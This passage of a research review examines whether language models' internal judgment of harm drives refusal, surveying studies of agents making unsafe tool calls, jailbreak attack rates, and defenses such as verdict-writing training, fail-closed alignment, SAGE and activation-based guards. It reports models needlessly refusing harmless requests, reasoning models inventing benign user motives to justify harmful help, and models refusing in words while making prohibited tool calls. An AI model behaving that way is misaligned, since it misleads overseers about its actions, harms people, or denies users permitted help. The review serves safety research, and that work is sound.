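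The models still encoded harm in the tool setting, where a harmfulness direction computed from chat requests separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. In chat, the models refused even at fairly low readings along a harmfulness direction, but with tools they refused only at higher ones. This resembles the gap in Chen and colleagues' experiment, except that refusal with tools still rose steeply with the harm reading. The internal judgment may therefore have more influence over deliberately harmful actions than over breaches of workplace policy. However, the comparison is observational, and the researchers measured refusal differently in the two settings, using an automated judge in chat and checking the models' commands when they had tools.

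Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, intervened on a similar signal. Their five models made unsafe tool calls on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that they had refused in chat. The researchers computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless chat requests, so the direction mixes harmfulness with refusal, as Arditi and colleagues' does. In four of the models, the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma 3 27B, which had made only about 40 unsafe calls. Where this worked, the models mostly called no tool at all. When they did call a tool after the intervention, the call was unsafe at least 80% of the time.

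This suggests that a harm-related signal partly influences whether an agent carries out a harmful request. The figures can't be compared directly with the 1.0% to 3.6% in Chen and colleagues' study, which measured shifts in preference rather than prevented calls. The direction is also an imperfect measure of judgment, since removing it made two of the five models refuse more often in chat.

A written refusal does not reliably mean that a model acted safely, either. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found 219 cases in which a model refused in words but made a prohibited tool call, even though its instructions stressed safety. They scored the text of the final reply, after all the tool calls had ended, so in some of these cases the model may have acted first and refused too late to prevent the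 action.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found that seven open models wrote refusals alongside 33.6% of the tool calls they made in response to harmful requests. The tool only fetched a web page, so a model that fetched the page and then declined to use it might have done no harm. Mistral 7B, by contrast, called the tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests but gave harmful answers from memory to most of the others. An agent's robustness therefore depends on both its actions and its answers.

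## Whether reasoning about safety before answering makes the verdict count

In the agent experiments, a verdict written just before an action changed the action, while the internal state behind the verdict had almost no effect. Many chat models now reason in writing before they answer, so they could state a verdict on every request. Whether stating a verdict makes them more robust depends on what they write and how training connects the writing to the answer.

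### Why written text can change an answer

Inside a language model, information never flows back to an earlier layer, so a judgment that forms in a late layer can reach only the later layers of the tokens that follow. Once the model writes the judgment down, every layer can use it. For a reasoning text *t*,

P(refusal | request) = Σ P(*t* | request) × P(refusal | request, *t*)

where the sum covers every text the model might write. A written verdict can matter only if different texts lead to different answers.

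*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested whether reasoning affects the answer in four open reasoning models. For each of 1,946 prompts, each model wrote five reasoning texts and then five answers following each text. An automated judge scored how far each answer complied, from 0 to 1. In all four models, scores varied less among answers that followed the same text than among all answers to the same prompt. Because the five texts differed only by chance, the comparison works like a randomized experiment and shows that the reasoning affects the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the standard deviation among answers to the same text was only 0.003, partly because the model refused many prompts regardless of its reasoning.

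Reasoning can influence the answer without containing a verdict. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome on the prompts where reasoning mattered most. For one harmful request, the researchers supplied two opening sentences that restated the request in similar words without giving a verdict. Over 15 attempts with each, the average compliance score was 0.98 with one sentence and 0.00 with the other. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning determined the outcome more gradually.

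An agreeable first word from a reasoning model is weak evidence that its final answer will be harmful. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that words such as "Okay" dominate the model's last layers as it begins to reason, whether the final answer turns out safe or harmful.

### Judging the request or judging a draft

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, trains a model to recall written safety rules in its reasoning and apply them to the request. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to reason over the rules, and reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a judge model scores highly for safety. OpenAI used this method for GPT-OSS-20B.

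Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, argue that a model should judge its intended answer instead of the request, because an attacker can disguise a request but an answer to it usually makes the harm obvious. Their method, Answer-Then-Check, trains a model to write a short summary of the answer it would give, analyze whether that summary breaks a safety policy, and then either answer or refuse. The verdict appears in a part of the output that the developer can hide from users.

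The researchers fine-tuned two models on about 80,000 examples and also made versions with GRPO, which rewarded safety in both the draft and the final answer, and helpfulness on harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of safe responses, averaged over plain harmful requests and seven kinds of attack, and the percentage of harmless requests refused in three collections, the last of which contains requests that resemble jailbreaks.

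| Model and training | Safe responses | Needless refusals: XSTest | Needless refusals: OKTest | Needless refusals: jailbreak-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 50.1 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 90.5 | 2.8 | 11.3 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 99.3 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 31.3 | 5.6 | 15.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 89.5 | 3.6 | 11.3 | 1.6 |
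| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 98.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 11.2 |

The fine-tuned models gave far fewer harmful answers and mostly refused fewer harmless requests. Better judgment would be expected to produce both changes, but greater caution alone would not. The GRPO versions showed the same pattern on the first two collections, but Qwen's version refused 11.2% of the harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, so its refusals may depend partly on a request's form. The classifier that scored safety also supplied the GRPO reward. A different classifier gave similar final figures for Llama (95.8% and 99.6%) but rated the original model higher, at 65.3%.

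Judging a draft answer may not be much better than judging the request. Cao and colleagues built their own version of deliberative alignment by training a model on the same requests as Answer-Then-Check, but with an analysis of the request in place of the draft and check. This model gave safe responses to 84.7% and 95.5% of requests under two attacks, compared with 89.8% and 96.8% for Answer-Then-Check. The larger difference is about 16 of 313 requests, which is roughly the margin of error, and the two models needlessly refused requests at nearly the same rate. Cao and colleagues trained their version only on worked examples, so the comparison doesn't test OpenAI's full method.

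Instructions to reason about safety seem to have less effect than training. When the researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to check each request against safety policies in its reasoning, it responded safely to 76% of requests under the same two attacks and refused 27% of harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that a general cue to think step by step hardly changed how often models from four families refused harmless requests. The text the models had learned to write during safety training made a much larger difference.

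### What the check contributes

The drafts give some evidence that the check affects the final answer. The fine-tuned model's drafts for plain harmful requests scored 0.62 on a scale where 1 is harmless, while its final answers scored 0.98. The model often outlined a harmful answer and then withheld it. In Llama 3.1, a harmful draft passed the check in 2.4% of cases, averaged over plain requests and three attacks, and 3.7% of final answers were harmful, so the model can rarely have judged its draft unsafe and then given harmful help anyway.

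This close match does not prove that the verdict causes the refusal, since the refusal could have been determined before the model wrote the draft. A direct test would reverse the verdict and change nothing else. Cao and colleagues came closest to this by supplying a ready-made approval with the request. Safe responses fell from 96.3% to 92.7% on average, and from 89.8% to 78.3% under the attack that already fooled the check most often. The effect is modest, but the approval came with the user's text and without a draft, so the model may not have treated it like a verdict it had written itself.

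The GRPO version is the most robust, but its robustness depends least on the check. Its drafts averaged 0.995 on the same scale, compared with 0.79 for the fine-tuned model. GRPO rewarded safe drafts, so the model learned to avoid the harm before it reached the verdict.

### Verdicts after every step

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, trained models to end each reasoning step with a marker that labels it safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. They first fine-tuned the models on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, with most of the markers supplied by a safety classifier. They then added a loss that trains the verdict directly:

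loss = −log (*P*(correct marker) / (*P*(correct marker) + *P*(opposite marker)))

If a model gives the correct marker a probability of 0.6 and the opposite marker 0.2, the fraction is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Training pushes this fraction toward 1.

In Llama 3 8B, this training cut the success rates of three attacks from 52% to 1%, from 36% to 2% and from 46% to 4%. Needless refusals did not rise noticeably in the Qwen and Mistral models tested, and the share of harmless requests that Qwen2.5 14B fully answered rose by 4.8 percentage points.

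The researchers also trained versions without the markers, and versions with the markers but without the extra loss. Averaging their figures over seven models and three attacks gives these success rates:

| Training | Average attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0 |
| Safety reasoning without markers | 20.0 |
| Safety reasoning with markers | 14.5 |
| Safety reasoning with markers and the extra loss | 7.0 |

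Safety reasoning without explicit markers accounts for 34 of the 47 points of improvement. The markers and the extra loss account for the other 13, which is the best evidence here that training a model to write a verdict helps. The benefit was uneven, since removing the markers raised one attack's success rate on Vicuna 7B from 37% to 82% but slightly lowered the success rates of two attacks on Llama 3 8B. Each figure is based on 100 requests, so small differences are weak evidence.

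In a further test, Zhu and colleagues took three reasoning models trained to write verdicts and cut their reasoning short, so that the models answered almost immediately. Attack success averaged 11.2%, compared with 7.2% with full reasoning and 49.8% before training, so about 90% of the improvement remained. Most of the protection must therefore come from how training changed the weights, and writing out the verdict adds relatively little. The shortened responses averaged about 30 words, so many were probably brief refusals. Measuring how often the models refused harmless requests under the same condition would show whether they could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

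### Reasoning effort under the judgment-exploiting attack

Hoang and colleagues tested whether more reasoning protects models from their judgment-exploiting attack. They changed each model's reasoning setting and left the attack the same.

| Model | Attack success, no reasoning (%) | Attack success, most reasoning (%) | Reasoning tokens at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.7 | 0.2 | 3,843 |
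| GPT-5 | 99.0 | about 51.5 | 3,825 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 98.8 | 76.3 | over 1,600 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 43.5 | 95.2 | over 2,400 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 93.7% and 96.2% at every setting. GPT-5's 99.0% is identical to the figure for GPT-5 Chat and may come from that model, in which case it isn't a baseline for the same weights.

Attempts to increase reasoning affected the models differently in these tests. Higher effort did not lengthen the reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote about 120 tokens at every level. Length alone cannot explain the other models' results. Attack success against GPT-OSS-20B fell to 6.9% at medium effort with only 484 tokens of reasoning, while Qwen became more vulnerable with about five times as many. GPT-5 did best at low effort, where the attack succeeded 33.7% of the time.

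The content of the models' reasoning probably matters more. Hoang and colleagues credit deliberative alignment for the GPT-OSS results and show examples in which the models recall safety rules that do not appear in the prompt. With such reasoning, the model reaches a verdict on the request before it starts the attacker's task. Reasoning about how to complete that task could have the opposite effect, which may have happened in Qwen. But these examples are only illustrative, and the model families differ in much more than deliberative alignment. A better test would train two copies of one model to reason at equal length, one about safety rules and the other only about how to complete the task.

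### Models that reason their way to compliance

Reasoning can also make a model less safe when nobody is attacking it. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, switched reasoning on and off in four sizes of Qwen3. The share of harmful answers rose with reasoning in all four. From the smallest model to the largest, it rose from 47.1% to 52.8%, from 31.7% to 40.8%, from 16.4% to 18.9%, and from 18.3% to 20.0%, though the rise in the largest could be due to chance. Each model had the same weights with reasoning on and off, so differences in training cannot explain the increases.

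Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested models that other developers had trained to reason about mathematics, code or science. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of plainly harmful requests, and the reasoning versions to between 60% and 95%. In 20% to 60% of these failures, the model reasoned its way to helping, for example by assuming, without any sign of this in the request, that the user was a security professional or was writing fiction.

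The models could still recognize harm. When asked directly, they labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe, but every request in that test was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. In over 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model wrote that the request was harmful or illegal before it gave a reason to help.

If judgment drives refusal, the model's internal judgment of harm should fall before it complies, whereas if the two are separate, that judgment should stay the same while it complies. Yong and Bach tested this in one 7-billion-parameter model, using one direction for perceived harmfulness and another for compliance. They measured the change along each direction over a self-jailbreaking sentence, then had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. The preceding text was identical for both versions.

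| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The excuse therefore lowered the model's perception of harm as well as making it more compliant. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction back after the excuse, the model refused again, and it refused more often as they added more of the direction. Both results support the view that judgment influences refusal. The prompted verdict could remain correct because the researchers asked for it without including the excuse.

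Judgment is still only part of the explanation. The reasoning model was already far more compliant than the original at the end of the request, before it wrote anything. The two directions may also partly measure the same thing, since their shifts are nearly equal and opposite. Kwon found that adding a harmfulness direction can make a model refuse indiscriminately, so the steering result would be more convincing with a test on harmless requests.

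*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to tell these failures apart in the text by labelling 56,931 sentences from 1,018 harmful or partly harmful reasoning traces by four models. One label marks sentences where the model recognizes a need to refuse and overrides it. Others mark sentences where the model recasts the request as permissible or gives the user a harmless motive, as in self-jailbreaking. About 69% of the sentences advanced the harm in some way, and 8.5% resisted it.

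The same remark that something is illegal counts as acknowledging risk if a refusal follows, but as a "performative" warning if harmful help follows. Because the labels depend partly on the outcome, they can describe how a failure unfolded but cannot be used to test whether acknowledging a risk prevents failure. The collection also leaves out safe traces, so it does not show how often a written warning leads to refusal.

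### Refusal signals that drop before the answer

A judgment can also last through the reasoning and still fail to affect the answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's last-layer activations and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In models with poor safety, the predicted probability of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. Models with better safety showed little or no drop.

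The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that suppress refusal. Disabling 3% of heads cut attack success to below 10% in the poorly aligned models. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common. The researchers then used the size of the drop to select training examples. Training on less than 2% of the dataset, selected this way, improved safety about as much as training on all of it.

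Like the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, this probe may mix refusal with harmfulness, because Yin and colleagues trained it on harmful requests that the model refused and ordinary requests that it answered. If the probe mainly detects harm, the model recognizes harm throughout its reasoning, but that information doesn't reach the tokens where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues found something similar in role-play attacks.

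These results seem to conflict with self-jailbreaking, where perceived harmfulness falls in the middle of the reasoning. But the two studies used different directions and mostly different models. Yong and Bach also selected traces that contained an excuse, whereas the refusal curves average over many traces, which could hide brief drops that occur at different points in each trace. Reasoning models may well fail in both ways, with an excuse weakening the judgment during the reasoning in some cases and the judgment lasting until just before the answer in others.

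### Restoring safety after reasoning training

Latif and colleagues tried to repair VibeThinker-3B, a small model trained to reason from Qwen2.5 3B. Their method, ESPG, uses evolution strategies, which need no gradients. At each step, it makes 30 copies of the model with slightly different random changes to the weights, scores their responses and moves the weights toward the changes that scored well:

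*θ*ₙₑw = *θ* + *αg* − *αλ*(*θ* − *θ*₀)

Here *θ* is the current weights, *g* is the direction that the scores favor, *α* is the step size and *θ*₀ is the starting weights. The last term, with strength *λ*, pulls the weights back toward *θ*₀ to protect the model's other abilities. For harmful requests, the safety of the answer makes up 75% of the reward and the safety of the reasoning 25%. For harmless ones, the reward depends on how helpful the answer is. During training, the researchers also prompted the model to assess each request before answering, but they removed that prompt for the final test.

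Training with ESPG on only 30 requests, half of them harmful, reduced harmful responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% of Qwen2.5 3B. Accuracy on a mathematics test hardly changed (93.0% before and 92.5% after). Without the pull toward the starting weights, the rate of harmful responses was 13.8%, not clearly different from the rate before training. After GRPO, it was 15.2%, but that run used different data and a different amount of computation, so the comparison doesn't show which algorithm is better.

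The result comes from one training run on one model, and the same AI judge scored the outputs in both training and testing. Latif and colleagues did not measure needless refusals on a separate set of harmless requests. Their reward was also based on whether the text was safe, not on whether the verdict was correct, so the improvement could reflect better judgment, greater caution or a habit of avoiding certain content.

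Yong and Bach added examples of safety reasoning to the original reasoning training. With as few as 50 of these alongside 1,000 examples on science and mathematics, their model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. It still wrote self-jailbreaking sentences in about 37% of its safe responses, but it had become less compliant overall and refused despite them.

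## What the experiments show about alignment techniques

Studies by Latif and colleagues and by Yong and Bach made reasoning models safer but did not show that the models judged harm better. The same uncertainty affects many alignment techniques, because each depends on an assumption about judgment. Some teach a model to understand harm, on the assumption that it will then refuse harmful requests. Others train the model to refuse without trying to improve its recognition of harm. A few make the safety judgment binding, so that a flag blocks the answer regardless of what the model would have written.

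### Teaching a model to understand harm

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model learns safety and general reasoning together. They argue that both depend on working out what the user wants, applying relevant knowledge and thinking through the consequences of an answer.

For each of 185,000 prompts, the pretrained model writes a document under headings that include relevant knowledge, possible consequences and the best way to respond. The headings are the same whether the prompt is a mathematics problem or an attempt to steal someone's password. The model then writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model removes poor examples, and the pretrained model learns to predict the remaining text.

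In three sizes of Qwen3, mid-training cut average attack success from 30.4% to 8.4%, from 34.1% to 6.6% and from 25.4% to 4.9%, and scores for general ability rose. The models had received no safety training before, so almost any such training should have helped. Later training that leaves safety out is a harder test. After fine-tuning on general tasks alone, attack success was 11.2%, 7.6% and 5.1%, compared with 26.3%, 13.6% and 11.6% for copies that had skipped mid-training. Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Leaving safety prompts and rewards out of GRPO lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's safety by 13.2 points without mid-training and by 1.4 points with it.

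It is less clear that better understanding produced the refusals. The training examples for harmful requests end in a refusal or a safe alternative, so the model also practices giving those responses directly. The researchers measured how the models answered, not how accurately the models judged harm.

Removing the material on intent, knowledge or consequences made the 4-billion-parameter model less safe and less capable, as expected from the argument. But attack success was 7.5% when the researchers used the reasoning text for mid-training and 22.8% when they used the same text for ordinary fine-tuning, so the text's lessons about harm can't fully explain the model's robustness.

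### Training the refusal itself

On-policy consistency training uses a model's response to a plain harmful request to correct its response to a disguised version. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model, a fixed teacher and a student. The student receives a jailbreak and writes an answer. The teacher receives the plain request and calculates how probable each token of the student's answer would have been. Training then reduces

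gap at token *t* = log *P*(token | jailbreak, earlier tokens) − log *P*(token | plain request, earlier tokens)

where the first probability is the student's and the second is the teacher's. If the student gives an agreeable word a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 1%, the gap is log 60 ≈ 4.1, and training makes that word less likely. The method is "on-policy" because the student learns from answers it has just written instead of from recorded ones.

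In three models, jailbreaks succeeded on 32% to 38% of 100 new requests before on-policy training and on at most 1% afterwards. Fine-tuning on the teacher's recorded answers did almost as well, at 0% to 4%. The methods differed more when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each defended model. In the two Qwen3 models, this attacker succeeded on about 12% and 4% of requests after fine-tuning on recorded answers, and on 0% and 1% after on-policy training. The paper gives conflicting averages for the recorded-answer method (13% in the abstract, 5% in the results), so the size of on-policy training's advantage is uncertain. Fine-tuning on recorded answers also reduced GPT-OSS-20B's scores on three ability tests to single digits, while on-policy training preserved much more of the model's ability.

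This method assumes that the model already refuses the plain request. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the method adds no knowledge, so a teacher that would help with a harmful request can't teach the student to refuse it.

They also used the method to train models to apply knowledge they already have. In one example, the teacher sees a note saying that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, and the student has to learn to warn a parent without seeing the note. On hazards from other domains, this worked better than recorded answers in two of three models and about as well in the third. Llama 3.1's score on harmless versions of the questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81, so it became somewhat too cautious.

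Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from the finding that removing a single direction can disable refusal. They call such models fail-open, because the loss of one part leads to harmful help. Their method finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it and trains the model to refuse without it. In the next round, it finds another direction, removes both and trains again, for ten rounds in all. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span every direction found so far, each activation *x* becomes

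*x*′ = *x* − *QQ*ᵀ*x*

A second part of the training keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

Across five models and six attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 28.4% to 1.6% after training. The best rival method, which trains a model to resist disturbances to its activations, reached 2.1%, but the difference between the two methods could be due to chance (p = 0.051). One attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma 2 9B.

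The evidence that the method creates backups is strong. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a version whose training had removed only the newest direction in each round, the rate rose to 97% in the same test. But the models also became more cautious. On average, the five models answered 79.6% of 50 harmless but alarming prompts, down from 92.4%, even though the training had included 200 other prompts from the same collection.

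Neither method aims to improve the model's judgment, and neither does TSC-GRPO. The two methods rely on the model's existing ability to recognize harm, because they use its own refusals of plain harmful requests as the standard. Backups for refusal should help when an attack suppresses the refusal signal, but probably not when the model doesn't recognize the harm at all.

### How the training method changes refusal

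*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three ways of training refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. The second adds reasoning that explains why each request is safe or harmful. The third is ORPO, a form of preference optimization that makes a preferred answer more probable than a rejected one. The table shows the results for each method in percent, averaged over the three models.

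| Training | Attack success: WildJailbreak | Attack success: StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 57.0 | 7.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.4 | 24.2 | 52.7 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 40.2 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| Preference optimization | 14.7 | 1.7 | 32.7 |

Adding reasoning reduced harmful help on one set of attacks and more than halved needless refusals, as would be expected if it improved the model's judgment. Preference optimization resisted attacks best, but some of its advantage could come from its data. It used a different set of 11,179 prompts, whereas the other two methods shared 20,000, of which 16,000 were harmless. The training also left Llama weak in general. Its three versions correctly answered between 28.5% and 35.5% of 200 general-knowledge questions, while guessing would get about 25%.

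The training method also changed how the models compute refusal. In all three models, the refusal directions after supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization were closer to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning. In Llama, one attention head had the largest effect on refusal after supervised fine-tuning, but after training with reasoning, most of the effect came from a layer of neurons.

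Nguyen and colleagues then steered the models toward refusal at two sets of layers: "recognition" layers, where the refusal direction is largest, and "execution" layers, which have the most causal effect on refusal. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering reduced attack success by 18.8 points at the recognition layers and 5.8 at the execution layers. This fits the view that an earlier signal of harm drives refusal. But this direction, like Arditi and colleagues', mixes harm with refusal, so the experiment doesn't establish that the "recognition" layers recognize harm.

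These results make it risky to generalize from one model to another, even when both started from the same weights. Amplifying a few detection heads, as Chu and colleagues did, may work after one kind of training and fail after another. Nguyen and colleagues found that steering a single head had little effect in one version of Gemma and made Llama repeat itself.

They conclude that none of the three methods has all three properties they want: refusal that is spread over many components, safety that does not reduce ability, and behavior that small edits can correct. This may be a limit of these methods rather than of safety training in general. Coalson and Hong spread refusal over several directions with little loss of ability, but did not test whether small edits could correct the resulting behavior.

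### Making the verdict binding

The other option is to leave the model's behavior unchanged and use a safety judgment to decide whether the user gets an answer. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) found a large gap between recognizing harmful requests and resisting them, which such a method could close. Under one attack, Llama 3.1 8B recognized 100% of harmful requests when asked to classify them but resisted only 34% when asked to fulfill them. Under another, Qwen2.5 7B recognized 84% and resisted 8%.

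SAGE (Self-Aware Guard Enhancement) is a method that needs no training. Before each request, it adds instructions to look for harmful content, including harm hidden inside an innocent-looking task, and to refuse if there is any and help otherwise. Unlike Answer-Then-Check, SAGE does not make the model write out its analysis. Across seven attacks, SAGE reduced the average success rate from 74% to 5% in Gemma 2, from 67% to 1% in Qwen2.5 and from 57% to 1% in Llama 3.1.

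Ding and colleagues also removed each part of the instructions separately and repeated two of the attacks. In Gemma 2, attack success rose from 0% to 84% without the analysis and to 87% without the response rule. The second figure is exaggerated because they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Without the rule, one attack had a success rate of 86%, but GPT-4o gave the answers an average harm score of only 1.16 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). In Qwen2.5, removing the rule increased both attack success and harm scores more than removing the analysis did. Asking for a judgment therefore helps, but some models also need an instruction to act on it.

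Ding and colleagues found that the instruction to judge a request also moved the activations for jailbreaks back toward those for plainly harmful requests. They measured this at the last token in the final layer, so the shift may partly reflect the answer the model was about to give. SAGE only slightly lowered scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and helpfulness, but those tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. SAGE also can't guarantee that the model acts on its verdict, because the same model has to follow the rule. One attack still succeeded 18% of the time against Gemma 2.

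Zhao, Huang and colleagues used their harmfulness score to build Latent Guard, which classifies requests using activations the model already has to produce, rather than its written answer. It uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples as reference points, and a developer can block any request with a positive score before the model writes anything.

One experiment compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 on cases that the chat models had handled wrongly. Llama Guard 3 is a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify requests. Each cell gives the percentage of cases that Llama Guard 3 classified correctly, then the percentage for Latent Guard.

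| Request | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with an optimized string | 100 / 100 | 99.2 / 91.0 | 97.8 / 100 |
| Jailbreak by persuasion | 0 / 41.6 | 6.8 / 65.0 | 17.8 / 75.0 |
| Jailbreak with a prepared scenario | 76.0 / 100 | 50.0 / 100 | 91.4 / 53.5 |
| Plain harmful request that the model accepted | 45.5 / 93.9 | 37.3 / 59.3 | 59.4 / 54.6 |
| Harmless request that the model refused | 84.4 / 100 | 50.0 / 78.5 | 50.0 / 91.6 |

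Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in three. Its advantage shrank on unfamiliar material. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2% of unsafe inputs and cleared 92.6% of safe ones. The Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions of Latent Guard caught about a third of unsafe inputs and cleared just over 80% of safe ones. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% of unsafe inputs but wrongly flagged almost two-thirds of safe ones.

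On another set, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions caught only 20% to 53% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from each category, such as 50, raised this to 83% to 96%. The models evidently encoded much of the information the guard needed, but the original reference points did not capture it.

Separate classifiers are more accurate overall than probes but need more computation. Guan and colleagues compared probes on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with classifiers that read the finished text. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, against 0.996 for Qwen3Guard, a classifier from the developers of Qwen. The gap matters more in a practical setting, with thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms. Qwen3Guard then caught 96.8% of harmful responses with 5.6% false alarms, while the probe caught 98.6% with 19.0%. However, Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times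 as much additional computation as another of the probes.

They also tested whether a guard can make up for lost safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised attack success against a 14-billion-parameter model from 5.8% to 50.0%. The researchers passed its finished answers through the larger Qwen model, read that model's activations with a probe and replaced every flagged answer with a refusal. Attack success fell to 4.2%, and refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. When a guard can block an answer,

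harmful answers delivered = harmful answers written × share that the guard misses

By this formula, the probe missed about 8% of the harmful answers. Before the ordinary fine-tuning, blocking had reduced attack success only from 5.8% to 2.1%, so the probe missed about 36%. The few attacks that beat the well-trained model seem to have been harder for the probe to catch too, so developers can't assume that the two defenses fail independently. The attacks were not designed to fool the probe.

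| Technique | Assumption about judgment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety mid-training | A model that understands harm will refuse | Attack success of 5% to 8%, but no test of judgment |
| On-policy consistency training | The model already refuses the plain request | About 1% or less against trained attackers |
| Fail-closed alignment | The model registers harm, but its refusal needs backups | 1.6% on average, 21.5% at worst |
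| SAGE | The model recognizes an attack when told to check | 1% to 5% on average in three open models |
| Latent Guard | The internal judgment survives the attack | Caught 42% to 100% of jailbreaks, but weak on unfamiliar data |
| Separate guard | Another model recognizes what the first one missed | Cut attack success from 50.0% to 4.2% |

### Whether safety training should blunt judgment

Hoang and colleagues' experiments would justify weakening a model's judgment only if the protection recurred in new training runs and came from weaker judgment rather than a loss of skill at classification. The judgment-exploiting attack would also have to be the one that works best against the model. Attackers can try several methods and keep the most successful, so blocking one achieves little if another succeeds as often.

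The benefit would also have to outweigh the harm to users with harmless requests. Random rewards cut Llama 3.1's accuracy from 79.4% to 71.0%. Suppose a developer used the model's verdicts to block requests, and it misjudged harmful and harmless requests at the same rate. Out of 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, the original model would miss about 2 harmful requests and block 204 harmless ones. The weakened model would miss about 3 and block 287. Both would filter requests poorly, but almost all of the weakened model's additional errors would be blocking harmless requests.

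Weaker judgment would affect some guards more than others. SAGE relies on the model's own assessment, so weaker judgment would probably make it less effective. Latent Guard would become less effective only if the model's internal judgment weakened along with its verdicts. It kept working after fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests, but that training left the harmfulness score almost intact. A separate classifier would be unaffected because it has its own weights. It can also have good judgment without the weakness that Hoang and colleagues describe, since it gives only a verdict and never writes the harmful answer. An attacker who can see its verdicts could still use them to search for requests that pass.

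Blunting a model's safety judgment may not be necessary. Deliberative alignment trains a model to use that judgment, which may be why GPT-OSS-20B resisted the attack that exploits it when the model reasoned.

### Whether better recognition is enough

The opposite conclusion is that a model which recognizes harm well enough will be safe. This would require models to give harmful help only when they miss the harm:

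P(help) = P(missed) × P(help | missed) + P(recognized) × P(help | recognized)

Better recognition prevents failures in which the model misses a harmful request, but it may not prevent failures on requests the model recognizes as harmful. In Ding and colleagues' example, Llama 3.1 identified every harmful request when asked to classify them, yet still failed to resist 66% of them. More accurate prompted judgments could not have prevented those failures, because the model had already classified all the requests correctly. If the attack weakened the model's internal judgment while it was answering, improving that judgment might have prevented some of them.

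When a guard's verdict is binding, the system blocks nearly every request the guard recognizes as harmful, so the main remaining problem is the guard's mistakes. This protection comes from the system a developer builds around the model, and it does not show that the model's own judgment controls its refusals.

### Whether recognition is irrelevant

Even when training improves refusals directly, a model must be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in some way if it is to refuse the former and answer the latter. A model that can't do this could still refuse every harmful request by refusing everything. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues came close to producing such a model when they used only harmful prompts for mid-training. Attack success fell to zero, but needless refusals rose sharply and general ability dropped. A mixture with 25% harmful prompts gave the best balance.

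A narrower and more plausible claim is that training can make a model more robust without making its prompted judgment more accurate. On-policy consistency training and fail-closed alignment may both do this. Researchers could test this by asking the models to judge the same harmful and harmless requests before and after training. If the verdicts stayed the same while robustness improved, better prompted judgment could not explain the improvement.
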